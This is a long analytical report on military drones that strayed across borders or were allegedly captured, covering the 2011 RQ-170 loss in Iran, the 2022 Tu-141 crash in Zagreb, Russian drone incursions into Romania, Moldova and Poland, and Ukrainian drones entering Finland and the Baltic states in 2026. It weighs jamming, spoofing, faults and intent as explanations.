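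In The Christian Science Monitor's *How valuable is downed US drone to Iran?* (2011), Dan Goure, another defence analyst, reduced the possibilities to an electronic attack or "a glitch in the command-and-control system". The physical evidence is consistent with both, so the choice depends on how much one has to assume to accept each explanation.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves open |
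|---|---|---|
| Jamming, then false signals and a landing | Modest damage, covered underside, quick recovery by Iran | A position error of at least 225 km; precise tracking of a stealth aircraft |
| Jamming, then an empty fuel tank | Modest damage, Iran's early claim of electronic warfare | Why the drone stayed in Iran |
| Guidance failure | Lost link, no return, a shallow crash | What failed |
| Guidance failure and crew error | The same, and why nobody crashed the drone on purpose | Whether the anonymous officials are right |

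A guidance failure is the explanation that requires the fewest assumptions. American drones of that period crashed often, and the Reaper whose crew lost control of it over Afghanistan in 2009 also flew towards a foreign border without turning back. Jamming may have played a part, and no public evidence rules it out. The full account, in which the drone landed in Iran because its navigation system placed it at its home base, is the least likely of the four explanations.

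Supporters of the hijacking claim reasonably ask why the US let a secret aircraft fall into Iranian hands if it had only malfunctioned. Ynetnews reported that members of Congress were angry that the drone could not destroy itself, and Fars reported that it should have erased its sensitive data in a malfunction but had not. AFP's source explained why the crew did not crash it deliberately, and a drone with a failed guidance system might not have obeyed an order to crash. A missing or broken self-destruct mechanism is a design fault, though, and does not show that anyone hijacked the aircraft.

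### How a claim became a fact

The engineer's account changed as others repeated it. The engineer had described false signals, but Goldsmith, summarizing the interview a day later, said Iran had taken over the drone's computer systems, and Fox News wrote that Iran had been able to "reprogram" its GPS system. Either would require access to the aircraft's software, which the engineer had said was unnecessary. SecurityWeek's *Reports Say U.S. Drone was Hijacked by Iran Through GPS Spoofing* was more careful and attributed the hijacking to "unconfirmed reports".

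By 2025, some coverage had become less cautious. The EurAsian Times' *U.S. Stealth Drone Lands In Iran!* reports that the case is widely regarded as the first documented use of GPS spoofing in combat and refers to "Iran's success". It describes the drone as landing fully intact on an Iranian air base, although the engineer admitted damage and the Monitor mentioned no air base. It also reports that Humphreys corroborated the technique for encrypted signals, but he told Congress in 2012 that his results did not extend to encrypted receivers. The article cites no new evidence for the capture, only the 2011 interview and later experiments on other equipment.

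### Copies and later claims of control

Iran has since displayed several drones that it presents as copies. Defence industry sources told the U.S. Naval Institute that the first, shown in May 2014, was a crude fake, according to Fox News' *Iran's drone clone latest in long line of fakes, experts say*. In November 2014 Iran claimed to have flown a 60 per cent scale version, and the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace commander, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, joked that he might give the Americans one if they lifted sanctions, Majumdar reported. Iran displayed more in 2016. They had the right shape, but they carried their missiles externally, which spoils their stealth, and seemed to have no undercarriage, according to The War Zone's *Iran Unveils Fleet of Combat Drones, Claims They’re Copies of Captured RQ-170*.

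Better evidence that Iran had built a working aircraft came from Israel, an opponent of Iran. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace, and an Israeli military spokesman and a cabinet minister both called it a copy of the RQ-170, as Morris and Eglash (2018) reported in the Washington Post. This confirms that Iran learned something from the captured airframe. The copies do not help to explain how the original came down, because engineers can measure a wing equally well whether it is in one piece or three.

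Iran has claimed other captures by electronic means. In February 2019 Hajizadeh said that seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq had been "brought under our control", and Fars published video as proof. The video shows a drone, probably a US Army Grey Eagle, making a forced landing on rough ground, and then an explosion destroying an overturned drone, almost certainly the same one. Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* compared the on-screen coordinates with satellite images. It placed the scenes near Haditha in western Iraq and dated the crash to between June 2016 and August 2017. A reader later narrowed the date to one week in July 2016.

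Bellingcat judged the footage genuine but found no sign in it that Iran had controlled the aircraft. A hijacker could have crashed the drone much harder or flown it towards friendly territory. The footage could have come from intercepting the drone's return link or from a recording obtained from a US ally. Iran-backed militants in Iraq had already intercepted unencrypted Predator video with cheap software by 2009. Receiving a drone's video does not allow someone to steer it, but Hajizadeh's statement conflated the two by mentioning control and monitoring in the same sentence.

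Since 2020, the US Air Force has disclosed only where the RQ-170 has served, such as a 2009 deployment to South Korea. No official American explanation of the 2011 loss appears to have followed. The aircraft is still in use, including over Venezuela in January 2026, so the Air Force has a reason not to disclose any weakness that the loss revealed.

### What record would settle it

The American ground control station should have recorded the last minutes before the link broke. Rising noise on the link would suggest jamming, and error messages from the navigation system would suggest a fault. But these records cannot rule out false signals, because in the engineer's account those began only after the link broke.

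The satellite images that officials cited would be more useful. An image taken before anyone moved the aircraft would show whether it was intact, whether its wheels were down and whether it stood at the end of a long, straight track. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Panetta spoke of Iran "having obtained those parts", which suggests that he believed the aircraft had broken up. Publishing such an image could end most of the argument, but it would also reveal how detailed American satellite images were in 2011.

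Pilots and airlines might hold independent evidence. Signals strong enough to mislead a drone would probably have disturbed GPS receivers on airliners crossing eastern Iran, unless the attackers used a narrow beam. Reports of interference from the first days of December 2011, or a clear absence of them, would help test the engineer's claim that Iran misled the drone with false GPS signals.

The best record of the flight, if it survives, is in Iran. The drone's computer may have stored its satellite position, inertial position and height until it reached the ground. If false satellite signals had guided the drone to a landing, the two positions would differ by more than 225 km, while a guidance failure would have left a different pattern. The Americans said the onboard computers were heavily encrypted, but Hajizadeh announced in February 2013 that Iran had decoded all of the data, and he released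 video that he said the drone had taken while landing at Kandahar. If he was telling the truth, Iran could also release the data from the last flight, but it has not.

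## Russian drones in neighbouring countries and the Tu-141 crash in Zagreb

Late on 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a six-tonne Tu-141 drone crashed in Zagreb, Croatia. Russia and Ukraine both deny launching it. Croatia recovered the aircraft but, like Iran with the RQ-170, has not published the data in its memory.

### The Tu-141 in Zagreb

The Tu-141 is a 14-metre Soviet reconnaissance drone that takes off from a truck with a rocket booster, follows a preprogrammed route and is meant to land by parachute. The one that crashed in Zagreb entered Croatia from Hungary at 22:57 and flew over the country for seven minutes at 700 km/h, Defence Minister Mario Banožić said in the Croatian government's *Banožić*. At that speed it covered about 80 km before it fell beside a residence for 4,500 students. Nobody was hurt.

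The Tu-141 crossed Romania and Hungary before it crashed in Zagreb, flying at about 1,000 metres according to GDN Online. Radar can detect an aircraft at that height from far away, and NATO said its air defences had tracked it. Euronews' *Crashed military drone in Croatia contained 'explosives', say investigators* (2022) reports complaints from Croatian officials that nobody had told them. President Zoran Milanović said the drone flew over NATO countries for more than an hour. That is probably too long, since Zagreb is about 550 km from the Ukrainian border, or 47 minutes at 700 km/h.

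Accounts of what the drone carried changed several times. Janes relayed an early report that the drone had run out of fuel and that the impact, not a warhead, had caused the explosion. Three days after the crash, Banožić announced that searchers had found the flight recorder and parts of an aerial bomb, according to the Croatian Ministry of Defence's *Defence Minister about the aircraft crash in Zagreb* (2022). A Croatian broadcaster then reported that there were no traces of explosive. Prosecutors replied that their chemical results were only partial and did not allow a conclusion, N1 reported.

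Investigators presented their findings on 13 April. The fragments came from a Soviet-made OFAB 100-120 bomb with a Soviet-made trigger. The bomb contained an organic powder rather than TNT or another military explosive. The blast had broken the powder down too completely for chemists to identify it. An improvised filling would explain why the early tests found nothing.

The investigators also concluded that the drone hit the ground because its parachute failed. SpaceWar's *Drone that crashed in Zagreb carried a bomb* (2022), an AFP report, describes the fault as a malfunction of the automatic landing system. This is compatible with the early report about fuel, because a Tu-141 should try to land when its route ends or its engine stops. The War Zone asked why a drone on a one-way trip would carry recovery parachutes. Whoever converted it may have left the landing system in place.

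#### Who launched it

Banožić said at first that some signs pointed to Russia and others to Ukraine. N1 reported that he later told reporters the drone had come from Ukrainian territory, but that this left open "who was at that moment in Ukraine". Ukraine's defence minister had given him technical documents on a modified Tu-141. Russia's embassy in Zagreb said Russian forces had not flown the type since 1991. Ukrainian officials pointed to the red stars on the wreck and said Ukraine's own drones carried its coat of arms.

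The evidence moderately favours a Ukrainian launch. Ukraine had recently refurbished some of its Tu-141s, according to Janes, and a refurbished Soviet drone could still carry a Soviet star. The distance also makes a Russian launch slightly less likely. The Tu-141 has a range of about 1,000 km, which leaves some 450 km for the part of the flight inside Ukraine. The nearest Russian troops in Ukraine, west of Kyiv, were roughly 550 km from where the drone left the country. A launch from Belarus was possible, but would have required a large turn.

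If the Tu-141 was Ukrainian, it was probably meant to strike Russian forces but flew the wrong way. Croatian newspapers suggested that someone had confused Jarun, the district of Zagreb where it fell, with Yarun, a village in north-western Ukraine. Crews enter coordinates, not names, but the stored route would show whether the end point was wrong. The investigators refused to say where the drone had come from or whether Zagreb was its destination. In November 2022 Banožić told parliament that the NATO countries on its path had declared the operator's identity a state secret.

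### The record since 2022

The first Russian drone known to have come down in Romania crashed 70 km inside the country in March 2022, the same month as the Zagreb crash. It was an Orlan-10, a small reconnaissance aircraft that a crew steers by radio. Defence24's *Romania battles drones. Is it doing better than Poland?* (2026) concludes that its operators had lost control of it, probably near Mykolaiv or Kherson. From there it would have flown more than 500 km, far beyond the range of a line-of-sight link, so its lost-link profile must have failed too.

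Most of the later cases involve one-way attack drones or decoys. Russia attacks Ukraine with the Geran-2, a propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead, and the faster, jet-powered Geran-4. It also launches the Gerbera, a cheap decoy that draws fire from air defences. In September 2023 a drone crashed near Plauru, a Romanian village across the Danube from Ukrainian ports that Russia was bombing. Romania recorded few incidents until 2026, when they became common.

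Romania and Moldova publish the fullest counts, but they count different things.

| Country and counting body | Unit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Romania, defence ministry | Entries into its airspace | 33 by late July 2026; 47 by 24 September |
| Romania, defence ministry | Drones shot down | 4 by 24 September 2026 |
| Romania, interior minister | Public drone alerts | 466 by 17 November 2026, of which 422 in 2026 |
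| Moldova, army's Air Operations Centre | Overflights, explosions and finds of fragments | 124 by 30 November 2026, of which 87 in 2026 |

Romania counted 33 drone entries into its airspace in nearly four and a half years, then 14 more in 60 days, according to the July figure in BlackSeaNews' *У Румунії підрахували, скільки разів російські дрони порушували її повітряний простір* and the September figure in Dumitrescu's *Drone crashes in Romania’s northeast Suceava County, no damage or casualties reported*. The July figure is for Russian drones and the September figure is for drones of unspecified nationality, but this difference is unlikely to explain much of the increase.

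Defence24 lists two Geran-4s that Romanian F-16s shot down on 17 October and two Gerberas that entered from Moldova on 31 October. If the ministry counts each drone separately, Romania had at least 51 entries and six shoot-downs by the end of October. *Romania reports 422 drone alerts in 2026 in major escalation* (Dumitrescu, 2026) gives the interior minister's count of alerts, which is about nine times the number of entries because an alert can be issued for a drone that stays over Ukraine. Residents of northern Tulcea County received an alert on 24 September, although no drone crossed the border there.

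Frunze's *Noiembrie a adus un record de incidente cu drone în Republica Moldova* (2026) reports 20 incidents in Moldova in November 2026, the country's worst month of the year: 12 overflights, four overflights that ended in an explosion and four finds of fragments from drones that nobody saw in flight. Eight of the 20 occurred on 17 November, when the government temporarily closed all of Moldova's airspace. One drone flew over the capital, Chișinău, before it exploded in a suburb. PRO TV Chișinău's *Spațiul aerian al Republicii Moldova, încălcat de 19 ori în octombrie* (2026) reports 19 violations in October, with five of that month's six explosions on one day. The monthly totals therefore depend heavily on one or two nights of Russian attacks.

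On 24 September, the day of the 47th drone entry into Romania, Moldova reported four objects in its airspace. Defence24's *Drone crashed in Romania and Moldova* reports that some returned to Ukraine and at least one exploded near a farm.

The Baltic record is shorter, and it is harder to sort because some of the drones there are Ukrainian and strayed on their way to Russian ports. In September 2024 a Russian Geran-type drone with a warhead crossed from Belarus and crashed in eastern Latvia. In July 2025 two Gerberas entered Lithuania from Belarus, the second carrying about two kilograms of explosive. Officials often could not identify the owner of the drones that NATO jets shot down in 2026. After Italian jets destroyed one over Lithuania in September, a presidential adviser said that it had probably strayed but might have been Russian or Ukrainian, according to Kauno diena's *Įvardijo daugiau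 detalių*.

### Drones that radar lost or never saw

A drone that flies low enough can crash and be missing from these counts until someone finds it. On 14 August 2026, one crashed in Romanian woodland after flying undetected at a "very low altitude", according to Euronews' *Drone crashes in Romania after flying undetected at 'very low altitude'* (2026). Romania's defence ministry reported no casualties or damage.

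The curve of the Earth explains much of this. Over flat ground, a radar on a 30-metre mast can see a drone at 1,000 metres from about 130 km away, but one at 50 metres only from about 45 km. A Geran-2 flies at roughly 180 km/h and covers those 45 km in 15 minutes. Hills, trees and buildings shorten the distance further. Operators may also dismiss a faint echo. False alarms also occur, such as a Lithuanian alert in September 2026 that turned out to be a flock of birds.

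Operators can also lose a drone they have been tracking on radar. On 29 May 2026 Romania sent up two F-16s and a helicopter after a Geran-2, lost contact as it approached the city of Galați, and learned a few minutes later that it had hit a block of flats, injuring a woman and a child. On 8 September a Geran-4 vanished from Romanian radar 18 km inside the country and reappeared over Moldova, where it crashed. One of the two drones of 31 October left Romania. The ministry could not say whether the other had left, crashed or dropped out of view, according to Fakti.bg's *Romania scrambled four F-16s after two drones*.

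A drone tracked by radar throughout its flight may still crash before anyone intercepts it. On 20 August two Spanish F-18s and a helicopter took off to meet one, but it crashed on its own in an empty area near Grindu. *Another drone enters Romanian airspace, crashes in Tulcea County* (Popescu, 2026) reports no damage. Over land, pilots also wait until a drone is above open ground before firing. On 24 July fighters followed a Geran-2 for 80 minutes before an F-16 destroyed it near Padina, halfway from the border to Bucharest. Over the Black Sea, Romanian pilots have fired within minutes.

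### The entry into Poland in September 2025

Single drones that crash just over a border raise few questions about intent, because Russia's targets on the Danube are only a few hundred metres from Romania. The roughly 20 drones that entered Poland on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025 are harder to explain. The Estonian defence minister said that nobody had detected them in advance, according to WTOP. Polish and allied aircraft shot down at least three, the first time a NATO member had fired on Russian aircraft in this war, according to Net.hr's *Tajanstveni dron ležao mjesecima u Poljskoj* (2026).

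Governments disagreed at once about what had happened:

- **Poland:** Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that many of the drones had come from Belarus and not, as before, from Ukraine. He rejected the idea of a mistake, and Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty.
- **Russia:** The defence ministry said that it had planned no strikes on Polish territory, that the drones in question could fly no more than 700 km, and that it was willing to discuss the matter with Poland.
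- **Belarus:** The chief of the general staff said that the drones had lost their way because of both sides' electronic warfare. He said that Belarus had shot some of them down and had warned Poland.
- **Allies:** German defence minister Boris Pistorius saw no sign of a navigation error. President Trump said that it could have been a mistake. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called Russia's conduct reckless whether or not it was intentional.

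#### Evidence for intent

The strongest argument that Russia sent the drones into Poland deliberately is the number that entered. Russia launched more than 400 drones at Ukraine that night, and about one in twenty ended up in Poland. Three nights earlier it had launched about 800, with no comparable incursion. If the drones had strayed independently because of faults in each aircraft, the difference would almost certainly not be due to chance.

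But electronic warfare does not affect each drone independently, because one spoofing transmitter shifts every drone in its range in the same direction. Strays can therefore arrive in a group. A powerful transmitter that was active on 10 September but not on 7 September could explain the whole difference. This explanation would also fit the route through Belarus, because a drone that flies west along the Belarusian border and misses its turn south towards Lviv will carry on into Poland.

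Press reports also described extra fuel tanks in some of the wrecks. The tanks undermine Russia's argument about range, because they show that the drones could reach Poland. They do not show that Russia aimed the drones there, since a decoy taking a long detour to western Ukraine would also need more fuel.

In March 2026 a worker at an open-pit lignite mine near Konin, about 350 km west of the Belarusian border, found a white triangular drone in a ditch. According to Net.hr, prosecutors said that it was unarmed and had apparently been in Poland for some time, and they linked their inquiry to the September entry. They did not confirm that it was the same type as the September drones. The mine is more than 750 km from the nearest point of mainland Russia. If the drone arrived on the night of the September entry, either the 700 km figure is wrong or somebody launched it from closer by, for example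 from Belarus or the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

All the public evidence about the drones' entry into Poland in September can be explained by electronic warfare sending them off course, if the interference was unusually strong. A deliberate test of Polish defences explains the evidence equally well without requiring such strong interference. The routes stored in the recovered drones could show which explanation is correct, but Poland does not appear to have published any.

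#### The missiles of November 2026

Two Russian missiles and what was probably a jet-powered drone came down in south-eastern Poland on 20 November 2026. Tusk again spoke of an "intentional provocation", mainly because European troops were holding an exercise nearby for a possible mission in Ukraine, according to Fakti.bg's *Donald Tusk*. Business Standard's *Russian missiles, drones land in Poland, Nato calls it a 'violation'* reports that one missile fell about 35 km from the exercise. Trump called it an accident, according to UA.News' *Russian Missiles in Poland*.

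The coincidence with the exercise is weaker evidence than it seems, because the exercise lasted two weeks and took place in the part of Poland closest to the fighting, so anything that strayed across during that time would have landed fairly near it. Russia had launched more than 400 drones and 110 missiles that night, and three of them, or about 0.6 per cent, reached Poland. The Polish military tracked 11 objects near the border, eight of which did not enter Poland. Tusk also said that foreign partners, including some in NATO, shared his assessment. They may have had intelligence that strengthens the case, but he did not describe it.

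### How investigators tell a stray from a deliberate flight

Investigators can draw on five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Points to a stray | Points to a deliberate flight |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | Live warhead, nothing worth attacking nearby | Camera or modem for sending back data |
| Fuel | Standard tank, run dry | Extra tank that no target in Ukraine would require |
| Radar track | Long straight line or slow drift | Repeated passes, turns at sensible places |
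| Stored route | Every waypoint in Ukraine | A waypoint across the border |
| Attack that night | Targets near the border, strong interference | No attack in the area |

Wreckage is most useful for identifying who made a drone. At Galați, searchers found a piece marked "Geran-2". Romanian experts confirmed that the drone shot down at Padina was Russian, and the government used this finding in a diplomatic protest, according to Libertatea's *Drona doborâtă vineri pe teritoriul României era de origine rusească* (2026). The drones that crashed in Romania on 3 May and 24 August had no warheads, but this shows little about intent, because decoys carry none whatever their intended destination.

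Often the only evidence of a drone's origin is the attack under way that night. Defence24 judged the drones of 24 September "most likely" Russian because Russia was attacking Ukraine at the time and earlier intruders had been Russian. This inference is reasonable over Moldova but poor over the Baltic states, where Ukrainian drones also pass on nights when Russia attacks.

Besides straying or attacking a neighbouring country, a drone can violate its border while under control and bound for a target in Ukraine. *O nouă dronă cu propulsie reactivă a survolat spațiul aerian* (Frunze, 2026) describes a jet-powered drone that entered south-eastern Moldova at 11:20 on 21 November 2026 and left for Ukraine five minutes later. At 11:31 it came back along the same line and left after a minute. A drone with a failed navigation system is unlikely to fly the same path twice, so this one was probably circling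 on a programmed route or being steered by a crew, and its path cut across a corner of Moldova. Other drones that returned to Ukraine after a short time, like the one that spent 20 minutes over Romania on 25 February, may also have been on such flights. Defence24 suspects that some of the spring flights were tests of NATO's reactions, which would look the same on radar.

The stored route is the best evidence of where the operators wanted a drone to go. Spoofing does not alter the stored waypoints, so if they all lay in Ukraine, this would show that the operators were not aiming at the neighbouring country. A waypoint across the border would be strong evidence that they were, though it could also be a typing error. If the drone also recorded its computed position, investigators could compare it with the radar track. A growing gap between the two would reveal interference or a faulty sensor.

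This evidence often does not survive, because an explosion on impact or a missile can destroy the drone's memory. In Lithuania, a military officer said that the drone's shattered state would make the investigation harder. In Latvia, French jets shot down a drone in June 2026, and the authorities gave up looking for the debris. According to OgreNet, the armed forces then said that they knew neither its type nor its country of origin, although they had already announced that Russian electronic warfare had sent it into Latvia. They may have had data on interference that day, but nobody can check the claim without the wreck.

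Governments usually announce within hours where a drone fell and, if they have the wreck, often identify its type and origin soon afterwards. They seldom explain why it came. Romania, Moldova, Poland and the Baltic states do not appear to have released a stored route from any of these drones, and Croatia kept the Tu-141's route secret. Some have good reasons, since a published route would show Russia how much its opponents can recover from a wreck, and radar tracks would show where their radar coverage is poor. An official statement that a drone strayed or came on purpose therefore usually rests on evidence that outsiders have not seen.

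## Ukrainian drones in Finland and the Baltic states in 2026

In January 2026 the head of Finnish military intelligence, Major General Pekka Turunen, warned that the risk of a drone drifting into Finland grew with every Ukrainian strike near the Gulf of Finland (Euronews, 2026). By December, stray drones had entered Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and NATO jets had shot down at least four of them. Most of the drones were Ukrainian. Unlike Russia, whose drones come down in Romania, Ukraine is friendly to the countries affected. It apologised for its drones and should know which routes it had loaded, but nobody has publicly proved why any of them strayed.

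### Late March

On the night of 23 March a Ukrainian drone crashed in the Varėna district of south-eastern Lithuania after an attack on the Russian oil port of Primorsk. Military Times reported that it had flown over Belarus. At about 2:30 a.m. on 25 March a drone from Russia exploded in the Krāslava region of south-eastern Latvia, about ten minutes after radar detected it. At 3:43 a.m. another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in north-eastern Estonia, less than 50 km from Ust-Luga, another Russian oil port, which Ukraine was attacking that night. The strike on the chimney injured nobody and did not affect the plant's output. Andrus Merilo, the commander of the Estonian forces, said the drone was almost certainly an attack drone or a decoy carrying explosives.

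The three crashes happened within about 48 hours, and air defences intercepted none of the drones. All three governments attributed them to the spillover of Russia's war, and Western officials described them as accidents. An earlier Ukrainian attack drone exploded about 80 km inside Estonia in August 2025. The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* reports that Estonian officials blamed Russian jamming for that incident too.

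On 29 March two drones crashed near Kouvola in south-eastern Finland, on a night when Ukraine again struck Ust-Luga. A Finnish fighter pilot identified one as a Ukrainian AN196, a long-range attack drone, but held fire to avoid damage on the ground, according to ArcticToday's *Finland reports territorial violation by drones at least one from Ukraine*. Finnish police found its warhead unexploded (Inayatullah, 2026, *Finnish police say stray Ukrainian drone carried warhead*), and Kyiv apologised. Two more drones came down in Estonia on 31 March. The Estonian defence ministry said that day that Ukrainian drones had entered "without authorisation", Janes reported.

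Some later accounts begin with the Finnish crashes, although drones had crashed in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia four to six days earlier. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) describes the Finnish crashes as the first major incident and says that Ukrainian drones had never struck anything in Latvia before May. The Krāslava drone exploded on Latvian soil, so the statement about Latvia is correct only if it means that this drone damaged nothing. Omitting the earlier crashes also leaves out a clue to the causes, because the Lithuanian and Latvian drones fell hundreds of kilometres from any port that Ukraine was attacking.

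### The Latvian oil depot and the first shootdown

On 3 May two more Ukrainian drones entered Finland during an attack on Primorsk, about 50 km from the Finnish border. Defence Minister Antti Häkkänen said "We will not allow this" and told Ukraine to plan its attacks so that Russian interference could not send drones into Finland, according to European Pravda's *Finnish defence minister condemns Ukrainian drones entering Finnish airspace* (2026).

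On 7 May several drones flew into Latvia from Russia, and one hit an oil depot at Rēzekne, where the tanks were empty. Latvian officials avoided confirming the drones' origin for several days, although they reportedly had evidence of it, and Ukraine eventually confirmed that the drones were its own. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned, and on 14 May Prime Minister Evika Siliņa announced that she would too. The coalition was already divided over national security, and the crash turned this into an open crisis, although many summaries simply say that the drones led to the government's collapse.

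On 15 May, Finland scrambled fighters and temporarily rerouted ships and aircraft after a suspected drone prompted an alert around Helsinki. Some arrivals from Asia were sent to Stockholm and to Rovaniemi in the far north (Insurance Journal, 2026). In the same week, a Ukrainian drone carrying explosives crashed undetected in Lithuania.

Hallam (2026) reported in *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* that on 19 May a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia for the first time. The jet was a Romanian fighter stationed in Lithuania. Ukraine apologised the same day. On 20 May people in Vilnius took shelter in underground car parks because of unidentified drones over Belarus, the first time this had happened in the capital of a NATO and EU country, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP.

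### June to November

The first shootdown over Latvia followed on 8 June. *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace* (Sytas and Laizans, 2026) reports that a French Rafale destroyed a drone near Berzgale, about 30 km from the Russian border, after NATO command approved the shot. The Latvian army immediately blamed Russian electronic warfare, although it never recovered the wreck. NATO jets shot down another drone over eastern Latvia on 14 August, and the Latvian authorities again considered Russian electronic warfare as the cause, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026). In September, Italian jets shot down a drone of uncertain origin over Lithuania.

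In other cases, no shots were fired. On 28 July Finland closed part of its airspace as a precaution, according to Știrile ProTV's *Finlanda a închis parțial spațiul aerian din cauza riscului unor drone ucrainene*. Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*, reported that Estonian radar showed about a dozen drones near the border on 1 September. One flew towards the Estonian city of Narva but turned back before crossing the border. Half an hour later another entered south-eastern Estonia but did not crash there.

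At least one of the stray drones was Russian, a Geoscan 701 mapping drone found in the sea off Finland in early September, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Geoscan 701 Mapping Drone Found Off the Coast of Finland* (2026).

On the night of 10 to 11 November, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace during a Ukrainian attack on north-western Russia that set fire to the Ust-Luga port area (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). Daily Baltic's *Drones trigger two air alerts in Lithuania as Latvia, Estonia warned* (2026) describes the path of one of them, which apparently entered Lithuania from Belarus near Druskininkai, may have crossed briefly into Poland, turned north past Marijampolė, Kaunas and Panevėžys, and left for Latvia. NATO jets found it but did not fire, possibly because of bad weather. The same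 drone probably then entered south-eastern Estonia near Krabi. If so, it flew more than 400 km over NATO countries.

On 27 November a drone briefly crossed into Latvia, which sent up an interceptor drone and NATO jets. The interceptor drone returned without identifying the intruder (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) reports figures that Martin Herem, by then defence minister, gave on 2 December. Thirty-nine Ukrainian drones had entered Estonia on 12 days, and six came down there, including the one that the Romanian jet destroyed. The remains of another lay in the Aakre area until 24 August, and nobody knows when it arrived. Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, so the true number of entries is probably higher. The other three countries do not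 appear to have published a comparable total.

### What interference can do to a drone

Officials and analysts mostly blame Russian electronic warfare for the drones going astray. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues that Russia relies heavily on jamming and spoofing because it has too few conventional air defences to deal with so many drones.

Satellite navigation corrects small heading errors during flight, but a jammed drone has to rely on its motion sensors, so its errors add up. Some targets are up to 1,000 km from Ukraine. Over that distance, a heading that is wrong by three degrees puts a drone 52 km off course, enough for one aimed at Ust-Luga to crash at Auvere. The earlier a drone loses the satellite signal, the farther off course it could be when it nears its target.

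The drone at Kouvola came down about 160 km beyond Ust-Luga, roughly along the course it would have flown from Ukraine. It may have lost its position fix, held its heading and flown past the port, or spoofing may have made it compute a position too far south. The unexploded warhead is slight evidence that the drone's navigation system did not register Kouvola as the target, but warheads can also fail to detonate for other reasons.

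Spoofing can push drones into another country even if the transmitter's operators only want to protect a port. For example, a hypothetical transmitter at Ust-Luga could make every receiver within 50 km compute the same false position, an airfield 60 km east of the port.

1. A drone arrives from the south. When it is 30 km short of the port, the operators switch on the transmitter, and the drone's receiver places it at the airfield.
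2. Its target now seems to lie due west, so it turns west.
3. The computed position never changes, however far the drone flies, so it keeps going west.
4. After 40 km, or 16 minutes at 150 km/h, it flies out of the transmitter's range. It is now in north-eastern Estonia, not far from Auvere.
5. It receives genuine signals again, computes its true position and turns back towards the port.

The example assumes that the drone's software gives satellite signals priority over its motion sensors. It would explain drones that spend only minutes in Estonia, as most of the 39 did, and one that heads for Narva and then turns round. But a drone whose route runs close to the border could leave the same traces. Ukraine has a reason to plan such routes, because Russian gunners avoid firing towards Estonia. Herem said this is how some drones seem to get through air defences unharmed.

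### Which cases fit which cause

The curve of the Earth limits a ground transmitter to affecting low-flying drones at short range. With a 30-metre mast and a drone at 100 metres, the limit is about 55 km. Comparing that range with the places where drones came down narrows the possible causes.

| Case | Distance from the port under attack | Could interference at the port explain it? |
|---|---|---|
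| Auvere, 25 March | Under 50 km | Yes |
| Kouvola, 29 March | About 160 km | Yes, if the drone lost its position there and flew on |
| Krāslava, 25 March | Over 400 km | No |
| Varėna, 23 March | About 700 km | No, unless it had turned back |

The drones in Lithuania and southern Latvia must have gone off course much earlier in their flights. Russia or Belarus may have jammed or spoofed their navigation signals somewhere along the route. The Russian bases near the Gulf of Finland are too far away to be the source, and so is Kaliningrad, which is about 260 km from Varėna. A mechanical fault or a wrongly entered route could also explain the deviation.

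The long flight of 11 November is hard to explain as drift. The drone flew from central Lithuania towards Krabi, and the same course would have taken it on to the area around Ust-Luga, so its navigation system seems to have had a roughly correct position. Something may have pushed it west over Belarus, after which it recovered its true position and flew straight towards its next waypoint, across the Baltic states. Herem said that nobody could give a substantiated explanation for this drone. The possible causes he listed for the Estonian cases include mistakes in a drone's settings, technical faults, electronic interference and damage from Russian fire.

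Interference across the region is well documented. Military Times cites a Defense News investigation that traced the signals to their sources. It also quotes Ralf Ziebold of the German Aerospace Center, who said the signals were meant to stop attacks by drones and other weapons that use satellite navigation. Forsal.pl, a Polish news site, reports that Finnish authorities have identified Russian electronic warfare bases around St Petersburg and in Kaliningrad. On 8 June Latvia said it had detected Russian electronic warfare before the drone crossed the border.

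Public maps of interference rely mainly on reports from airliners. At 10,000 metres an airliner can pick up a transmitter more than 350 km away, while a drone directly below it at 100 metres may not receive the signal at all. A map that shows interference over all of Estonia is therefore weak evidence of what a drone that crashed there received.

### Does Russia redirect the drones on purpose?

On 19 May, the Ukrainian foreign ministry's spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, wrote that Russia was redirecting drones into the Baltic states and "does this on purpose", according to United24 Media (2026), a Ukrainian state outlet. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said the same that day. In June, President Zelenskyy made the milder claim that Russia sometimes alters the course of Ukrainian drones, according to European Pravda's *Zelenskyy explains how Ukraine can help Baltic states deal with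 stray drones* (2026).

Deliberately redirecting a drone across a border would not be difficult. In the White Sands experiment, attackers needed to know a drone's position to within a few metres to steer it precisely, but pushing a drone across a border 50 km away does not require that accuracy. In the example above, the operators would only have to choose a false position in the right direction. A false position at an airfield east of the port sends drones west into Estonia, and one at an airfield to the west would send them deeper into Russia. Accidental and deliberate redirection can therefore use the same equipment and produce the same flight path, differing only in why the operators chose the false position.

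Russia would benefit from deliberately redirecting Ukrainian drones. Mārtiņš Varguļs, a former senior official in the Latvian defence ministry, told The Times that Russia may have found that diverting single drones causes a good deal of chaos at little cost and lets it test NATO's air defences and decision-making, UNIAN reported in August. Latvia's government fell after one such incident. But the benefit could be accidental, since an operator defending a port gains from any signal that turns drones away, wherever they go. Ukraine also has an interest in the claim that Russia redirects the drones deliberately, because it would shift blame away from Ukraine's own planning. Forsal.pl reports that Ukrainian intelligence supports the claim, but Kyiv does not appear to have published the evidence.

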